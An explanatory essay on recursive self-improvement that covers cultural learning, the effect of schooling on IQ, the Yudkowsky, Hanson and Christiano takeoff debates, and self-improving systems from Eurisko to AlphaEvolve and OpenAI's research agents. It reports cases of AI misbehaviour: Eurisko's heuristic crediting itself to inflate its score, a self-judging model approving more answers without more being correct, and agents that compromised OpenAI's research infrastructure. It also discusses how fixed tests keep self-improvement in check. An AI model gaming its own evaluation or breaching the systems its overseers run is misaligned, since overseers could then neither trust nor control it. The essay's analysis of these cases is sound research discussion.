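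Reading is her clearest example. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so genes for reading have had no time to evolve. Yet practised readers have a fast, automatic mechanism for recognising words. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, some of whom had never learned to read or had learned only as adults. In better readers, an area of the left visual cortex responded more strongly to written words. Readers can't observe how this mechanism works or turn it off when they look at a sign. In these respects it resembles the hidden algorithms that Yudkowsky placed at his cognitive level.

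Heyes thinks that babies learn to imitate by ordinary association, although imitation looks much more likely to be innate. A baby can see her father raise his eyebrows but can't see her own, so it is hard to explain how she could know which muscles to move. Heyes thinks babies learn to connect the sight of a movement with making it by watching their own hands, looking in mirrors and, above all, spending time with adults who copy them. If so, a culture that gives babies more of these experiences will produce better imitators.

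In a 2007 experiment, Heyes, Caroline Catmur and Vincent Walsh showed that such connections can change. When we watch someone move an index finger, our own index finger muscles normally become slightly more ready to move. This effect reversed after the researchers trained people to move the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the other way round. Heyes's account also fits a large 2016 study in which Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies several times in their first nine weeks and found no reliable imitation, although earlier researchers had reported that newborns copy faces. A small 1993 comparison of apes and human toddlers provides some evidence as well. Apes raised by people, including Kanzi, copied actions about as well as the toddlers, and apes raised by their own mothers did much worse.

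Heyes thinks genes still matter because they give humans a friendlier temperament than chimpanzees, a stronger interest in faces and voices, and more powerful versions of general abilities such as memory and self-control. In her view, these are enough for a child to start learning other abilities from its culture. Caldwell, a psychologist who studies how skills pass from person to person, considers it an open question whether other species could develop such culturally produced abilities.

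Heyes's critics reply that the finger experiment shows that adults can be retrained but not how the connections first formed. In a commentary published with Heyes's summary of her book in 2019, Aida Roige and Peter Carruthers argued that the choice between instincts and gadgets is false. Many evolved abilities need practice to develop, so evidence of learning doesn't rule out genes that prepare children to learn some things more easily than others. Other critics doubt that imitation could have been so useful for so long without natural selection favouring children who learned it quickly. Heyes answers that cultural practices often change too fast for genetic evolution to keep up.

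Language is the hardest case for Heyes. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils created a sign language with its own grammar, though nobody had taught them one. This suggests children bring a great deal to language themselves. But the same community provides evidence for her view. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first signers, who had few signs for thoughts and beliefs, were poor at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. They improved after they learned more of these signs from younger people. Culture seems to have helped the adults understand other minds better, though it didn't give them the ability to invent a language.

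Heyes's case is strong for reading and reasonable for imitation. If she is right about either, culture has changed part of the cognitive level by giving people new mechanisms for learning, not just new facts. Yudkowsky could reply that culture has not changed the inherited process of associative learning that builds these mechanisms. This would preserve his claim that something stayed constant, but the constant part would be much smaller than "the brain". He would also need to explain why changes to that part matter so much more than changes to the mechanisms it builds.

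### What a year of school does

Yudkowsky imagined drugs that each added five IQ points, and the effect of schooling can also be measured in IQ points. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points.

Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used three kinds of study that try to avoid this problem:

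- Some studies compared people who had the same test scores when they were younger but then spent different lengths of time in education. The gain was about 1.2 points a year.
- Others examined people affected by a change in the law, usually one that made pupils stay in school longer. These found about 2.1 points.
- A third group compared children of almost the same age who fell on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, and found about 5.2 points.

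The last figure is the largest, perhaps partly because those children were still at school when they took the tests. But some of the other studies found gains that lasted into old age. The average across all three methods was 3.4 points. We can't multiply this by twelve to get the effect of twelve years of school, since later years might add less.

A year of school therefore appears to do roughly what one of Yudkowsky's weaker drugs would, but whether it does depends on what the extra points reflect. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common general intelligence. A drug that made the brain work better would presumably raise general intelligence. Schooling might instead teach separate skills that help on tests, such as a larger vocabulary and a habit of looking for patterns.

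The meta-analysis found gains in every broad category of test but couldn't distinguish between these explanations. An earlier study suggests that education improves separate skills. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary analysed the scores of 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took more tests at about 70. After allowing for the early scores, they found that education was linked to better performance on particular tests, and that adding a link to general intelligence didn't explain the results any better. They studied only one group of people, all born in 1936, so the question remains open.

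If schooling teaches separate skills, Yudkowsky can say that it adds knowledge and methods without changing the underlying ability. Hanson would give this distinction less weight, since in his view someone who had improved enough separate skills would have a better mind. The test scores don't show which view is right, because IQ tests measure how people compare with one another, not how much anyone can invent.

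### How shallow is "comparatively shallow"?

Yudkowsky relied mostly on comparisons between different brains to argue that the effect of writing and science on the brain was "comparatively shallow." A fair test would also compare similar brains with and without culture. There are four combinations of brain and culture, and we have some evidence about three.

| | Without human culture | With human culture |
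|---|---|---|
| Ape brain | Simple traditions, such as fishing for ants | Kanzi, who understood many spoken requests but did no science |
| Human brain | Probably few distinctively human skills, though nobody could ethically test this | Language, mathematics and science |

Human culture does fairly little for an ape, so the brain matters a great deal. But if Herrmann and colleagues are right, a human brain also achieves little without culture, so it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

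We can still ask what explains a particular difference in ability. Brains are the main reason humans can do science and chimpanzees can't. Culture is the main reason people today can do far more than people could fifty thousand years ago, since human brains have hardly changed in that time. Yudkowsky emphasised the first comparison, and people who say humanity was already improving itself emphasise the second.

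Yudkowsky's phrase, then, is fairly accurate about how deeply culture has changed the mind. Culture has added mechanisms such as reading, and may have added imitation, but there is no sign that it has replaced the brain's basic way of learning. The phrase would be badly wrong about the size of culture's effects, but Yudkowsky didn't mean it that way, since he granted that writing and science had shaped history. Those effects are awkward for his forecast because they show that a shallow change to a mind can have huge consequences, though they leave open what a deep change would do.

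Neither comparison shows what happens when a mind that already has a rich culture gets a better brain. Human brains evolved before there was any science for them to use. An AI that redesigned itself would start with the whole written record, so the human case might understate the effect of a better design. But it might overstate the effect if most of the human gain came from acquiring culture for the first time, which can happen only once.

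### Evolution was not selecting for scientists

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an argument of the second kind in his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds". He expected AI to transform the world quickly but fairly smoothly, with the world economy doubling over a four-year period before it doubled in any one-year period. The speed of human evolution was a problem for this view. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) points out that humans split from chimpanzees about seven million years ago, while animals with brains have existed for perhaps five hundred million years. If AI research since 1955 had followed the same proportions, machines would go from a chimpanzee's level to a human's in about a year, though the review calls this comparison forced.

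Christiano replied that evolution in chimpanzees was "not primarily selecting for making and using technology", or for science or culture. Chimpanzees needed to find fruit and get along with each other. Since natural selection had not been improving the abilities that later made humans powerful, simple changes may have been enough to improve them greatly. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, so sales shoot up overnight when it finally does. AI companies, by contrast, want their products to be useful from the beginning, so they should find the easy improvements as they go along.

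Yudkowsky answered that the human brain was not selected for science either. Natural selection favoured people who could chip handaxes, carry water and outwit one another, and the same brains turned out to be general enough to design nuclear power stations. He took this to show that an ability can suddenly become useful far beyond the tasks that produced it. He accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when engineers aim for generality, but he didn't think this showed it would be smooth. Astral Codex Ten agreed with Christiano that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight, and complained that Yudkowsky kept returning to it.

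Christiano's argument depends on developers improving what matters, but for years they mostly trained language models to predict text. In the discussion that Astral Codex Ten reports, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had improved steadily at this. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from the trend which practical abilities would appear, or when. The measure that developers were optimising improved smoothly, but useful skills appeared unexpectedly, much as they did in human evolution. Christiano said he was happy to predict gradual progress in practical measures too, such as how much people pay for AI's work. His case has become stronger as companies have begun to train models directly on programming and other paid work, because the companies are then less likely to overlook easy improvements.

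Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, explained the human jump differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. Pope noted that a brain learns far more in one lifetime than natural selection can put into the genes in a generation. For hundreds of millions of years, nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Once humans could pass it on, progress no longer had to wait for genetic change and sped up enormously.

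This is Hanson's account of the key difference, but Pope drew a further conclusion about AI. When developers train a model, what it learns goes straight into the model and stays there. They have never discarded almost all of that learning with each generation, so they can't get a sudden gain by starting to keep it. Pope still thought that AI might advance very quickly, for example if it began to contribute to AI research, but he denied that human evolution is a reason to expect this.

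Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replied in 2025 that this leaves out the fact that humans built science and technology without a more advanced species to learn from. They came up with ideas, judged which ones made sense and kept building on those. Language models learned mostly from what people had already worked out. An AI that became able to make open-ended progress as humans do might therefore still advance suddenly, even if its developers had always saved what it learned.

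Sotala's summary of Hanson's argument about chimpanzees ends with a test that both sides could use. If humans pulled ahead because they stopped losing knowledge at death, we should ask whether anything valuable is still being lost that could be saved in future. A great deal is still lost, because even an experienced surgeon can put only part of her skill into words, and the rest dies with her. A trained AI can be copied whole, including the skills it can't explain. Pope is right that this is nothing new for AI, since developers have always been able to copy their models. But being able to copy the skill of the best human experts would be new, and it would become possible once models could do those experts' work. Each copy would then start with everything the previous one had learned.

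## What have self-improving programs shown about the distinction?

By the time Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, a weak AI had already redesigned itself, though nobody had seen a powerful one do so. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could change the rules it used to look for new ideas, including its rules for changing rules. People can't rewrite their own brains this way. More recent programs rewrite their own tools, speed up their own training or edit the numbers inside a neural network, so we can compare what happens when programs improve different parts of themselves.

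### A program with rules about rules

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program, AM, which Lenat finished at Stanford in 1976. AM started with about a hundred simple concepts from set theory and a couple of hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for making and judging new concepts. It reached numbers, multiplication and primes, and then produced little of interest. Lenat thought rules meant for sets were a poor guide to these later concepts, and AM had no way to write better rules.

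In Eurisko, Lenat stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a record with separate entries for when to use it, what to do and how valuable it had been. A heuristic that worked on concepts could therefore also work on heuristics. One heuristic was to make narrower versions of anything that was usually useless but occasionally very valuable. Many heuristics fit that description, possibly including this one, so Eurisko could apply the heuristic to itself.

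Eurisko's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament of the game Traveller, which Lenat had never played. Players had to design a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits, following a thick book of rules. Eurisko simulated battles night after night, changing both the fleets and its heuristics for designing them, and settled on many small, slow, heavily armoured ships. Most of the other players brought a few large ones, and Lenat won. He won again in 1982 under new rules, and stopped entering after the organisers said they would end the tournament if he won a third time.

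Each morning Lenat went through the night's results, threw out the bad ideas and steered Eurisko towards the good ones. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent, and said neither could have won alone. He didn't publish the program, so for decades other researchers had only his account of what it had done. By that account, a person and a tool won by improving each other's work, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a mind improving itself alone.

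Self-modification could also go wrong. One of Eurisko's new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible value, and Lenat couldn't see why. He found that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Lenat offered two explanations. In a 1984 paper with John Seely Brown, he argued that AM had done well partly because it defined concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language close to mathematics. A small change to one of them often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. Heuristics are longer and more complicated, so a small change to one usually produced nonsense. Eurisko's records reduced this problem, but only where Lenat had chosen entries that suited the subject. His other explanation, which led him to Cyc, was that the program knew too little about the world.

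Yudkowsky thought Eurisko was in one sense more recursive than people or natural selection, because it could alter the rules it used to alter itself. In his December 2008 account, its new rules worked noticeably better and even made a few further changes before the process flatlined, which in his terms meant that k was below 1. He thought Eurisko could push itself only a little way because it was much weaker at finding improvements than the human intelligence that had produced it. He also thought it had few opportunities at each level and soon used them up.

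These explanations can all be true, since a program with little knowledge will also be bad at finding improvements. They also support Hanson's objection that the ability to change one's own workings doesn't bring the wisdom to improve them.

Eurisko is a problem for anyone who ranks self-improvers by how deep their changes go. In a person, a heuristic would count as metaknowledge, because the person has a brain to apply it with. Eurisko had little besides heuristics to reason with, so changing them arguably changed its cognitive level. Yudkowsky said culture had left that level alone, yet culture achieved far more than Eurisko did. He could reasonably answer that depth matters only once the improver is capable enough to use it, but then depth alone predicts very little.

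### Better tools around a fixed model

A language model is trained on much of what people have written about programming, which gives it a great deal of the knowledge that Eurisko lacked. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which such a model improves the software around it. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the new system makes each change and tests the result.

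The system begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that lets it act. At first this code gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent examines the logs of its tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later improvement may build on it.

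After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software projects, up from 20 percent at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents now had more precise editing tools, made several attempts at each problem and used a model to choose the best attempt. On SWE-bench, the best agent did about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial ones.

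Zhang and colleagues also tried having the original agent make all the changes. Progress soon tapered off, which suggests that improving the agent that makes the changes helped, even though its underlying language model never changed.

The new tools also helped models that hadn't helped make them. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5 percent. With o3-mini, the score rose only from 23 to 33 percent. In human culture, too, people use tools that others made, and how much they gain from them depends partly on their own abilities.

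Most of these changes count as metaknowledge on Yudkowsky's five levels, because they are better ways of going about a task. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned and produce its output, stayed fixed, as the brain did during the history of science. So did the procedure for choosing which agent to modify. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because it takes so much computing power. Their system counts as recursive self-improvement only in the broad sense of the term, which also covers much of human culture.

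### A program that sped up its own training

AlphaEvolve improved the process that produces the language models it uses. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Gemini models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests score each version and help select which ones to develop further. Google applied this to part of Gemini's training, the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Computers split this calculation into blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the blocks. This made the calculation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

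The difference between those two figures is an example of Amdahl's law. Making a calculation 1.23 times as fast saves about 19 percent of its time. If that reduced total training time by 1 percent, the calculation must have taken about 5 percent of the total, and even an instantaneous version would have made training only about 6 percent faster.

The feedback was weaker still. Suppose that training Gemini 1 percent faster made the next gain of this kind 1 percent easier to find. That next gain would be about 0.01 percent, and each later one would again be a hundredth the size of the last, so this loop alone would have a k of about 0.01. Saving engineers' time probably mattered more, since days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert work.

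The change also didn't alter Gemini's design. AlphaEvolve changed how the computer divided up the arithmetic but not what it calculated, so training should produce essentially the same model slightly sooner. This reaches Yudkowsky's metacognitive level, the process that builds the mind, but only by making that process faster, like speeding up natural selection without changing which animals survive.

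Google has since extended the loop to hardware. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers now regularly use the system to design TPUs, Google's AI chips, and have built a circuit it designed into the next generation. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The arrangement resembles Yudkowsky's thought experiment about engineers who run on the chips they design. But those engineers did all the design work, whereas AlphaEvolve can work only on problems whose answers software can score.

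### Changing how a model learns

Several systems from 2026 try to improve training methods or change the model itself. In *RSI-Opt* (2026), one agent uses instructions, notes and a code library to improve optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. Another agent studies the results and revises that material, which later generations inherit. But the reviser's own instructions, the scoring rule and the weights of the underlying language model never change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the agent that makes the improvements.

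Agents that are free to change how a model learns often don't try. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gave agents ten research projects and four hours on a powerful chip to rewrite the training algorithm in each. A hidden test then scored a model trained from scratch with the new code, on a scale where 0.1 matches the original algorithm and 1 is the best possible result. Most submissions didn't change how the model learned, and these averaged 0.126. The ones that did averaged 0.226, about a seventh of the way from the original algorithm's score to the best possible result.

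This fits Yudkowsky's idea that changes nearer the root of the tree have larger effects. The evidence is weak, though, because stronger agents may have been more willing to attempt deep changes, or such changes may have been easier in some projects. The low scores also suggest that finding a better way to learn is hard even for an agent with full access to the code.

Other systems change a model's weights. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) presents HASE, which trains a small language model while also revising two files in the software around it, one of which contains the model's instructions. This is somewhat like giving an engineer both schooling and better equipment. HASE's tests included searching for formulas that predict share returns.

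In most systems of this kind, a model may choose what to learn from, but a standard training procedure then adjusts the weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) removes that step with SELFWRITE, a system in which the model writes a program that directly edits the model's weights. Of these systems, SELFWRITE is the closest to rewriting one's own neural circuitry. But a model's weights hold both its knowledge and its ways of thinking, and an edit could change either, so some edits may just be an unusual way of learning something.

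The table compares the main systems. The levels are approximate.

| System | What it changes | What stays fixed | Closest of Yudkowsky's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Heuristics, including those that alter heuristics | Much of the underlying program | Metaknowledge and cognitive |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and working methods | The model's weights, the tests and the procedure for choosing agents | Metaknowledge |
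| AlphaEvolve | The speed of one calculation in training, among many other programs | What that calculation works out, and the tests | Metacognitive, but only its cost |
| RSI-Opt | The methods an agent uses to improve optimisers | The model's weights, the reviser's instructions and the scoring | Metaknowledge about the metacognitive level |
| HASE | The model's weights and two files around it | The rest of the software | Cognitive, knowledge and metaknowledge |
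| SELFWRITE | The model's weights, directly | The test that accepts or rejects an edit | Cognitive or knowledge |

### Why the test stays out of reach

To decide whether a change is an improvement, the recent systems in the table all rely on a test that the program can't rewrite. *Recursive Self-Editing* accepts an edit only if it passes a fixed test on problems that the editor never sees, because a model that repeatedly trains itself can drift off course. Without such a test, a program can reward changes that aren't improvements, as Eurisko did with its credit-taking heuristic. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite a more recent example. A model that judged its own answers approved more and more of them, while the share that were correct stayed the same.

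Yudkowsky treated protected levels mainly as a constraint that had held back earlier kinds of progress. In these programs, researchers protect one level on purpose because the loop works badly without that protection. An AI improving itself alone would also need a reliable way to tell whether it had succeeded. It could quickly test itself on mathematics or programming, but it might need slow experiments to find out whether it had improved at biology or business.

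It is also hard to tell whether a program has become better at improving itself or has merely become better. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Most of the 90 tested the final product, but only 22 percent tested the results of running the whole loop more than once. Researchers can test the improver with what Chen and colleagues call a swap test, in which they give an early version and a later one the same starting system and budget, then compare what they produce. Only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver did this.

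The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver does not meet this standard, because the two improvers soon had different agents to work on. Part of the later gap could come from those agents rather than the improvers' skill.

The swap test resembles the one Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, which would give researchers better or worse versions of their own product. Researchers can now run such a test on programs and measure the strength of a loop instead of arguing over whether to call it recursive. To show that the gains compound, they would have to repeat the test with successive improvers and find that the gains grow.

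### How much AI research does AI do?

In the most important loop, AI companies use their current models to build the next ones. Researchers can study a small version of this loop in the system from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which repeatedly rewrites a research agent's code and grades each version on AI research tasks. Every version gets the same budget, so none can score higher just by using more computing power. Inside a company, the loop also includes researchers, managers, data centres and safety rules.

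OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, though this figure measures how long agents ran, not how much they achieved. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

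In a November follow-up subtitled "The jagged frontier", OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

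Such unevenness limits how much the whole process speeds up. If agents could instantly do 46 percent of all research work and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 1.9 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller or larger, because the 46 percent covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks. Computing power may also become a tighter limit.

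Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. In the Epoch AI report *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The two findings are compatible, because AI can be improving quickly at research and still be unable to do the whole job.

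For now, people remain a large part of the loop. OpenAI says they set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. The loop also includes an institution that can stop it. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release.

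This is much closer to Hanson's picture of people, tools and organisations improving together than to a program rewriting itself in isolation. But Hanson also expected the gains to spread, and a company can keep its best research agents to itself. Improvement could speed up inside a few companies without any single program ever being able to improve itself on its own. Whether one company gets far ahead would then depend on how quickly the others can make or copy the same improvements.

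The OpenAI figures also make one of Yudkowsky's boundaries less clear. In his scheme, programmers supply an AI's metacognitive level until, "after some point", the AI supplies it itself. At OpenAI, this handover is happening task by task. Agents now do much of the monitoring, some of the coding and hardly any of the high-level planning. People and agents together already change how the next model learns, which is a part of the improver that culture did not change in humans. The remaining question is how much the work speeds up as agents do more of it.

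### Does rapid progress need self-rewriting?

In 2022 Nate Soares, then running MIRI, asked whether the argument for rapid progress had ever depended on self-rewriting. Yudkowsky and others had once expected a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that would rewrite itself until it became superintelligent. Deep learning had made this path look less likely. But Soares thought the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it far surpassed people. Recursive self-improvement was still a good argument for this, he wrote, because an AI good enough at designing AI can improve its own design even if it has no other way to improve.

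Paul Christiano agreed that AI would improve AI but thought Soares and Yudkowsky were assuming that early AIs could improve only some of their own parts and would soon run into diminishing returns. In this picture, a single innovation may then push k above 1, and progress accelerates without human help. People do most of the research until shortly before this happens, so they get little warning.

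Christiano himself saw improving AI as one of many jobs that people do. He expected AI to take over parts of it at around the same time as parts of other jobs, and research to then speed up over years. He thought k would be above 1 well before any dramatic takeoff, but that progress would at first be slow by human standards. Forecasters could therefore extrapolate from the speed of existing progress instead of guessing where a threshold lies.

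Christiano predicted that AIs would improve AI by doing ordinary programming and machine-learning research, with a lot of imitation and oversight of humans. He expected this to happen in large laboratories with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's reports fit this prediction well. Christiano contrasted his prediction with Yudkowsky's older suggestion that an AI might have a sense for code, comparable to human vision, that would make it far better than people at programming.

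He also predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year or more in other fields, with about a trillion as his middle estimate. If the pace doubled while AI was still doing little in other fields, Yudkowsky's picture would look more plausible. OpenAI said in its September report that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but it gave no figure for the overall pace, so the report doesn't show whether the pace has doubled.

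Christiano thought Hanson accepted more of the argument than people gave him credit for. Hanson expected brain emulations to come first, but he thought stranger AIs that could double their own productivity in weeks might follow within a few years. So Hanson disagreed about what would happen first and whether one party would keep the gains, but he did not deny that AI would improve itself extremely quickly.

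Soares replied that his own forecast did not depend on recursive self-improvement. He thought it would probably play some part, but that it would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque neural network. He also suspected that he or Yudkowsky had sometimes confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. Natural selection brought our ancestors to that threshold, but he said that many further gains then came from a process that was neither natural selection nor recursive self-improvement.

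In humans, that other process was largely culture. Soares was therefore using human history as an example of rapid progress without recursive self-improvement, while Tyler and Chollet treat the same history as an example of recursive self-improvement. Soares's argument works under either description, because it requires a mind capable enough for its discoveries to build on one another. Human minds became that capable without rewriting themselves.
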